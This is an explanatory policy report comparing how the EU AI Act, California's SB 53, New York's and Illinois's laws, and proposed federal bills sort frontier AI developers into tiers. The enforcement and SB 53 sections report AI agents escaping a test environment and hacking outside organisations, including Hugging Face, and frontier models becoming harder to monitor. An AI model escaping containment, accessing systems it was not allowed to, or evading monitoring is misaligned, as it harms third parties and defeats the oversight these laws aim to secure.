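The lower tier mostly requires providers to share information. A company that builds a medical chatbot on another provider's model needs to know what the model can and can't do, and copyright holders want to know what it was trained on. Article 53 doesn't require the provider to make the model safer or test it for dangerous abilities.

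The open-source exemption covers fewer models than are commonly called "open". The provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and anyone must be free to use, change and redistribute it. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or if, as Meta's Llama licences have done, it requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The provider can't charge for the model, though it can charge for optional support. The European Commission also regards it as charging if the model is available only through the provider's own website with paid advertisements. The rationale for the exemption is that published weights already provide much of the transparency that documentation would. The copyright duties remain because weights reveal little about training data.

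Upper-tier duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, which in the Commission's view begins with the large pre-training run. Whatever the same provider develops from that run counts as the same model. This addresses one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections, that nobody can say when a repeatedly updated model becomes a new one. The provider has to keep its risk assessment current instead of starting again with every update. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

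### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short, and a company could read its requirement to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" in many ways. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting such requirements. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its Safety and Security chapter is for those in the upper tier.

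A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will evaluate its models, what level of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. It must then examine four risks for each model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it sends the AI Office a report with its reasons, normally by the time of release.

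The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the company can show that its model is similarly safe to one already assessed or can't find a qualified evaluator. A company has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The security duties for a model end once its developer publishes the weights, because they can no longer be stolen.

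This is far more concrete than Article 55, but the company still sets its own standard of acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge that standard, although the law contains no numerical limit to compare it with.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories when the Commission first published the list in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. A year later, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* stated that most of the relevant providers had signed and were implementing the Code. (The longer list of more than 180 organisations that the Commission published in August 2026 belongs to a separate code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

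Signing the Code is voluntary. For companies that sign, the European Commission focuses its supervision on whether they follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a point-by-point comparison with the Code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signing doesn't give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. Only formal technical standards can do that, and the Code is a stopgap until they exist.

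### Models and systems

The Act's better-known risk pyramid is a separate classification, and it applies to AI systems. A model is a component, and it becomes part of a system when somebody adds things such as a user interface. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes four classes of system:

- The Act bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring.
- High-risk systems, for example those that sort job applications or control borders, need risk management, logs, good data and human oversight.
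- Chatbots and deepfakes carry transparency duties, so that people know they are dealing with AI.
- All other systems have no duties under the Act. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of systems would be in this class.

A model's tier depends on what it can do and how much compute was used to train it, while a system's class depends mainly on its use. Suppose a software company uses Giant to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The software company has the duties for the tool, which is a high-risk system, and Giant's developer has the duties for Giant, which is a systemic-risk model. If a games company uses Giant to write dialogue, the game may be minimal-risk, but Giant's developer has the same duties as before. A recruitment tool that runs on a tiny specialised model is high-risk even though the model belongs to neither tier.

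Article 53's documentation requirement connects the two sets of rules, because the software company needs facts about Giant to meet its own duties. If Giant's developer sells the recruitment tool itself, the developer has both sets of duties.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators explain that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The main change was a delay for high-risk systems:

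| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance for models marketed before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

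The amendment also softened a duty to train staff in AI and extended some relief for small firms to slightly larger ones. It added a ninth banned practice to the Act, covering tools that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the overview in the European Commission's *AI Act*. Enforcement for general-purpose AI is now centralised in the AI Office, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. The office therefore also supervises systems whose provider made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most other systems.

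The two tiers for models did not change. The Commission's consolidated text of Article 52 shows no amendments, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the bill was still under negotiation that the delay wouldn't affect the office's powers over general-purpose models. For 16 months, the Commission can therefore enforce the strictest rules for models, while most of the duties triggered by use in sensitive areas such as recruitment don't yet apply.

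### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for providers with a turnover above €500 million. Giant's developer, with revenue of $5 billion, could be fined up to about $150 million, and a small start-up could in principle face a fine larger than its revenue. Refusing a request for information is itself an offence, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

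The European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which it had already been holding with providers for a year, and to use its formal powers if those aren't enough. It sent formal requests within about three weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, dates the first ones to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found them more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

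Recent incidents partly explain the timing. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson publicly raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the possibility had been raised in connection with specific incidents.

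The Commission then questioned both companies about the incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) says that by late November the Commission had asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

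The public record so far consists mostly of questions, which is normal for a regulator's first four months. It doesn't yet show whether the regulator can check what companies report about themselves, and the upper tier relies heavily on those reports. A provider estimates its own compute, runs most of its own evaluations and judges whether its own risks are acceptable. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and their supporters ask the EU to build the capacity to check such claims independently.

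The AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies as enforcement began, according to Fortune (2026). Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.

### Models that a company never releases

The Hugging Face incident also raised the unsettled question of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's own technical report, which found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a company could argue that a model it never releases has no provider and therefore no duties attached to it.

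Andrš argues that such models may still be covered, with a fair amount of support. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act's preamble exempts other purely internal use, but the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exemption doesn't extend to systemic-risk models. The Commission's broad idea of a lifecycle may matter even more, because an internal research model from the same pre-training run as a model on sale in the EU is legally the same model, so the provider's duties already cover it.

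Article 2(8), however, exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. A preamble can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption as ending once a model is deployed, even internally, so a model that a company's own engineers use every day would no longer be exempt. But it concedes that some uncertainty remains for general-purpose models in particular.

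The Commission's case therefore seems strong for an internal version of a released model and weak for a separate research model that has never left the test environment. A model used only to help build the next model falls between the two, and the outcome may depend on whether a court considers that work "essential" to the products the company sells.

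## How do American laws and bills divide developers into tiers?

The United States has no federal law for frontier developers, so states wrote the first ones. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. All three laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover, and revenue to decide which of those developers owe the full set of duties. Two proposals in Congress would replace these tiers with national ones.

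### California's two lines

SB 53 is a much lighter successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, recounts that SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and put duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned the California report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues.

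The law he signed a year later still covers only the most expensive models. But according to its findings, in AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies may pose a catastrophic risk in future, and "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a company can't escape the upper tier by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. A start-up whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2025 to $3 billion in 2026 stays in the lower tier until January 2027, because the test uses the previous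 year's revenue.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

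| Provision of SB 53 | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new or substantially modified model (release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, contact details) | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life or health is in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
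| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the full version of any published document for five years after redacting it | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation, and tell them about this right | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | No | Yes |
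| Summarise risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in each model report | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statement about following the framework | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for warnings, with monthly updates to the person who gave the warning | No | Yes |
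| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A smaller frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. Safety staff can still sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them.

The most important duty is to write a framework explaining how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. SB 53 lets each company set these policies itself. The attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

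The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considers this a serious weakness. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* asserts that all three leading developers have weakened or avoided their own safety promises in the past two years. It adds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

It is hard to know how many companies the law covers. According to CSIS, Epoch AI estimated that only three models were above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS infers that the state laws would in practice apply to those two companies. The true number is probably higher, because outsiders can estimate a model's compute only when its developer reveals enough about it, and several leading developers reveal very little.

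### What New York and Illinois changed

The first version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53, with mandatory outside audits and whistleblower protections. The final text, which dates from the March 2026 amendments, omits both provisions, as well as an earlier draft's separate tier for distilled models. It uses California's thresholds and most of California's duties, but keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gives New York the power to write detailed rules.

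Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit them, whereas California and New York only require companies to disclose whether outsiders took part in their assessments. California's legislators added a similar audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Illinois doesn't license the auditors, as the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

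| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line for a frontier model | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue line for the upper tier | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Disputed |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Required in the upper tier |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
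| Filings on ownership and business details | No | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

The Future of Privacy Forum gives the Illinois deadline as 72 hours, but CSIS gives it as 15 days. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

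Other states may pass similar laws. A Massachusetts bill copies California's tiers. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would instead cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million on all its models over the previous year. CSIS thinks the Michigan criteria target cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek-R1, and that legislators may drop the criteria, as New York legislators dropped their bill's clause on distillation.

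### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the main study of SB 53 so far. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence. The law leaves companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, because they know most about the technology, and the government then checks their claims. According to the study, previously hypothetical risks were documented in the law's first year, when models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

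Ziosi and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" and list what California still needs. The state has too few capable evaluators to check what companies claim. It must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and it has not yet worked out how to address AI that fully automates AI research. Officials also have to settle basic questions such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answers. One joined the state office that receives incident reports, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

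The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was close to what SB 53's drafters feared, but California concluded that it didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state may therefore hear little about such incidents under the law.

A break-in that injures nobody can fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model each count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the risk meets the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, said that Newsom should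 have signed the first one.

OpenAI then asked for a stricter law, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. OpenAI acknowledged that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, warned that smaller competitors may be unable to absorb such costs. His concern is fair if the new duties would apply to every frontier developer, but less so if they would apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue.

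California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged that the company had misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

There is little other evidence about the first year. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey still regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules. The Hugging Face case doesn't refute this view, but a law meant to produce evidence has to require a report when something goes wrong, even if nobody gets hurt.

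### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft takes most of its frontier rules from the state laws. Its upper tier is about the same as theirs, but its lower tier is smaller because it covers developers above 10^26 FLOP only if they also have more than $50 million in revenue. A company with billions from investors but no customers would not be covered.

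In other respects the draft is stricter than SB 53. Large frontier developers would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" within a year of enactment and again every six months. The verifier would check whether the company complies with the law and whether its safeguards are adequate. An event could count as a critical safety incident without injuring anyone, so an escape like the one in July would probably qualify. The definition leaves out deception by a model, however, which SB 53 includes. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

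A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the draft's limits on state law, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

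### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets them out:

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each model; report critical safety incidents |
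| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements; register; undergo an annual independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Give a licensed verification organisation continuous access to assess its risk management |

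The bill measures these amounts over the previous 36 months and includes affiliates. It relies mainly on spending, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but the revenue condition weakens this approach because a company that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

The federal minimum requirements are an important change from SB 53, which lets companies decide for themselves what a good framework contains. A new official in the Department of Commerce, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would have 180 days to write them. The verifiers of very large developers would judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because a leading company can always point to enormous expected benefits, and there is no accepted way to weigh them against a small chance of thousands of deaths.

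If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model, whatever its developer's tier. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Ordinary violations of the act would cost up to $1 million per day, and violations of an emergency order up to $10 million per day. Wilful violations of an order would be a crime.

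None of this would apply to a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but Trahan's office doesn't mention any power to lower them or to designate a smaller model.

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. ARI also reported plans in the Senate Commerce Committee to consider frontier legislation. Congress has not yet enacted any of this legislation.

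### Preemption and the gaps between tiers

Both proposals include preemption, meaning federal law would displace state laws on the same matter. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a much broader version, a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

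The Great American AI Act draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model, whatever the model's size. The draft's federal duties start only above 10^26 FLOP and $50 million in revenue, so below those thresholds it would remove state rules on development without replacing them.

Use-triggered duties would mostly survive, because the draft preserves state laws on how companies offer AI systems and how people use them. A state could still regulate an employer that ranks job applicants with AI. Capability-triggered duties are more likely to be preempted. Suppose a state required developers of biological design tools to test them for help with toxins before release. The rule would be meant for models like Helix, the toxin-design model from the earlier examples, but a court could easily call it a regulation of development.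 The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same problem with chatbot laws. Rules about how a company presents its chatbot to the public look safe, but rules that force changes to training or pre-release testing may not be.

The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, independent audits, and incident reporting. It preserves general laws, rules on use and deployment, laws that protect minors, and states' rules for their own purchases of AI. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets, although the word "new" may leave room to argue that the clause doesn't cover laws already in force.

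Even this clause could leave gaps, because the federal and state tiers use different measures. For example, a company with a model above 10^26 FLOP, $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years is a large frontier developer in California and has to publish a framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be in the lowest tier because it has spent too little on AI. If the federal law displaced SB 53, the company would no longer have to publish a framework.

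If a state wanted developers below 10^26 FLOP to disclose their models' dangerous hacking abilities, a court would have to decide whether the clause covers catastrophic risks from any model or only from frontier models. If it covers any model, states could not require the disclosure, and the federal law would require nothing of these developers.

The bill's sponsors want one national standard to avoid what Representative Scott Peters calls a "fifty-state patchwork". Trahan describes the goal as "a single, clear national standard to build on" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A model developed in one state is sold in all of them, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the country. Differences in deadlines and definitions also cost money without making anyone safer. For example,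 a company may now have 72 hours to report an incident to New York and 15 days to report it to California.

So far, though, the three state laws share their thresholds and nearly all their main duties, and a company can meet most of those duties with the same documents. The sponsors' argument about a patchwork of state laws is stronger for future laws, since Michigan's bill shows that the next state may draw its tiers quite differently.

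ARI argues that Congress should not preempt any state frontier law until it has passed a strong federal one. In its view, a strong law needs standards that government sets and enforces, tests a model must pass before release, independent checks, and a fair procedure for stopping a dangerous model. Even then, ARI would have Congress preempt state rules only on the exact function it had taken over, and would not let companies use compliance with federal law as a shield against lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act meets some of these conditions through its minimum requirements and emergency orders, but it doesn't require a model to pass any test before release.

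CSIS gives another reason to let states keep regulating frontier AI. They have tried several versions of regulation, and although the heaviest have failed, Congress can learn from the rest. Federal proposals already copy the states' requirements for frameworks and incident reports. Illinois could soon provide the first American experience with mandatory audits, which would help Congress write its own audit rules.

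The case for waiting is stronger now, mainly because of the gaps. A federal law could avoid them by displacing a state duty only for developers that owe a matching federal duty. SB 53 already does something similar for incident reporting. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least equivalent. The office must withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule stops meeting that standard.

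### Three developers under three laws

Giant and Student, the invented models from earlier sections, show how the American tiers compare with the EU's. A new example, Comet, is a start-up that trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, earned $100 million last year and has spent $2 billion on AI development over three years. In this comparison, Comet and the developers of Giant and Student all sell their models in both California and the EU.

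| | Giant's developer | Comet | Student's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, including artificial data |
| Revenue last year | $5 billion | $100 million | $4 million |
| AI spending over three years | $9 billion | $2 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 | Upper tier | Lower tier | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Middle tier | Middle tier | Not covered |
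| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk model | Systemic-risk model | Presumed to be a systemic-risk model |

Giant's developer falls just short of the top federal tier, which starts at $10 billion in spending over 36 months. It has spent $3 billion a year, or $9 billion in total, so it needs an annual audit but not a permanent outside verifier. If it spent $4.1 billion next year, its three-year total would reach $10.1 billion and it would move into the top tier.

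Comet's duties vary the most from one law to another. In California, it can release its model with a basic report and no published assessment of catastrophic risk, because its revenue is far below $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would require a framework and an annual audit, because Comet has spent more than $1 billion. In the EU, Comet's revenue doesn't affect its tier, and it has the same safety duties as Giant's developer unless it can show that its model isn't among the most advanced.

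Student's developer has no duties under either American measure, even though Student has the same hacking ability as Giant. The EU's lower threshold puts the developer in the strict tier, but only because the EU's count includes the artificial training data.

The penalties differ just as much. If Giant's developer broke its framework once, California could fine it up to $1 million, which the company earns in less than two hours. A 30-day violation could cost it $30 million under the FRONTIER Act, and the EU's maximum fine is about $150 million. The same violation could cost Comet's developer nearly a third of its annual revenue under the FRONTIER Act, while California's law has no civil penalty for that developer.

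Suppose each model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, but nobody is hurt. Under SB 53, Giant's developer and Comet would probably not have to tell the state, for the same reason that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, both would have to report it, because the act's definition includes a loss of control without requiring an injury. Student's developer would not have to report it under either law. SB 53 encourages voluntary reports about smaller models, but only from frontier developers. In the EU, the Code of Practice would give all three developers five days to make a first report if the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

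## What would licensing, audits and safety cases add at the frontier?

American frontier laws mostly require a company to describe its own safety practices and then follow them. Licences, audits and safety cases bring in an outsider to judge the company. They differ in who the outsider is, when the judgement comes and, most of all, what happens when nobody can tell how dangerous a model is.

### How the three instruments work

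A licence is permission that a developer must by law get from a public authority before it acts. The authority judges applications against conditions set in advance, and can withdraw the licence if the holder breaks them. A government could require a licence for training, release, or both. A regulator that licenses releases can test the finished model, but one that licenses training has to rely on the developer's plans, because there is nothing to test yet.

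An audit is an outside check against a standard, usually after the fact and often once a year. How much it reveals depends on the standard. Suppose the developer of Giant, the hypothetical large model from earlier sections, has promised in its safety framework to test for hacking ability every three months. An auditor who checks the company against that framework will confirm that the tests took place, even if every one found something alarming. A failed audit doesn't stop the developer by itself, so the law has to add a consequence, such as publication or a fine.

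A safety case puts the burden of argument on the developer. Giant's developer would start with a claim, such as that releasing Giant will not materially help anyone carry out a major cyberattack. It can't argue that Giant lacks the skill, so it would have to show that users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring catches any who do, and that thieves can't copy the weights. A regulator or an independent expert then looks for holes in the argument. If the evidence doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, the developer can't proceed until it has better evidence or better safeguards. Britain has required offshore oil operators to write safety cases since the 1990s, following the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people.

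A company that must make a safety case has to argue that its new model is safe before going ahead, so it has to wait if tests are inconclusive. If it faces only an audit, it can go ahead with the same test results because it has broken no rule. Licensing could have either effect, depending on the license conditions.

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues set out an early version of the whole scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting so that governments could anticipate developments, and enforcement, which might include requiring a licence to release a model and perhaps to develop one. Most later proposals keep the standards and reporting but differ on enforcement.

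### ControlAI's three licences

The strictest of the current designs is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from a campaign group. It would make Britain's AI Security Institute an independent regulator with three licences to issue:

- A developer needs a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP. It has to submit plans for reducing risk, including a procedure for shutting the system down.
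- A cloud company or data centre needs a compute licence if it can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. It has to track its hardware and know who its customers are.
- Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model needs an application licence, which is automatic unless the application makes the model significantly more capable.

The compute licence would cover fairly small operators. About 320 Nvidia A100 processors, at the speed Heim and Koessler give, reach 10^17 operations per second, and such a cluster would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The regulator would still find it useful to know about these clusters, since a developer could spread one training run across several.

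ControlAI would also ban four kinds of AI regardless of size: AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that breaks out of its designated environment, AI that improves other AI, and any system for which nobody can make a robust safety case about its dangerous capabilities. The safety-case rule would apply even to Helix, the hypothetical toxin-design model that falls below every compute threshold, though the regulator could enforce it only after learning that Helix exists. The ban on AI that improves other AI is much too broad as written, because it would arguably outlaw distillation and much of the everyday work at any leading laboratory.

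### Two company blueprints

OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for a federal law eight days apart in June 2026, and the plans differ on whether the government may stop a model's release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines OpenAI's plan provision by provision.

OpenAI's plan relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Once CAISI had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large frontier developers would also hire an auditor every year, and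 developers above certain capability thresholds would undergo periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organisations.

The blueprint sets no numerical threshold for any of these tiers. It names the three state laws as its foundation, which suggests thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, but Congress would have to define "most capable".

Khan describes the result as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". The deadline rule weakens it further, because the evaluation matters least when CAISI is busiest. Khan would give CAISI a limited extension instead of allowing automatic release when the deadline passes. But Khan also sees a legitimate reason for OpenAI's choice, which avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public.

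Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria every year and might later add a threshold based on capabilities. Covered companies would assess four risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the others worse) and publish a report on them at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the company's best models would publish its own review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

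The framework offers legislators several options for enforcement. In one, an agency could act if a company skipped a required report, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the company, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes aviation regulation as the model. But an aviation regulator approves a design before the aircraft carries passengers, while most of these remedies apply after a model is released.

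To prevent abuse, legislators could forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk, but this optional safeguard would weaken the agency further. If Giant's developer and evaluator both thought Giant was safe enough, the agency could do nothing even if the government's own experts disagreed.

Anthropic's worry about abuse soon looked justified. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to restrict two of the company's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. LBC reported Anthropic's objection that the order was not fair, fact-based regulation. The department lifted the directive within three weeks, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, and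 ARI regards the two interventions as a de facto licensing scheme. The government's official policy was voluntary. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that a recent executive order had asked for a framework in which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The United States therefore briefly had something like licensing, but Congress had set no test for a model to pass.

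### The leaked bill and the November plan

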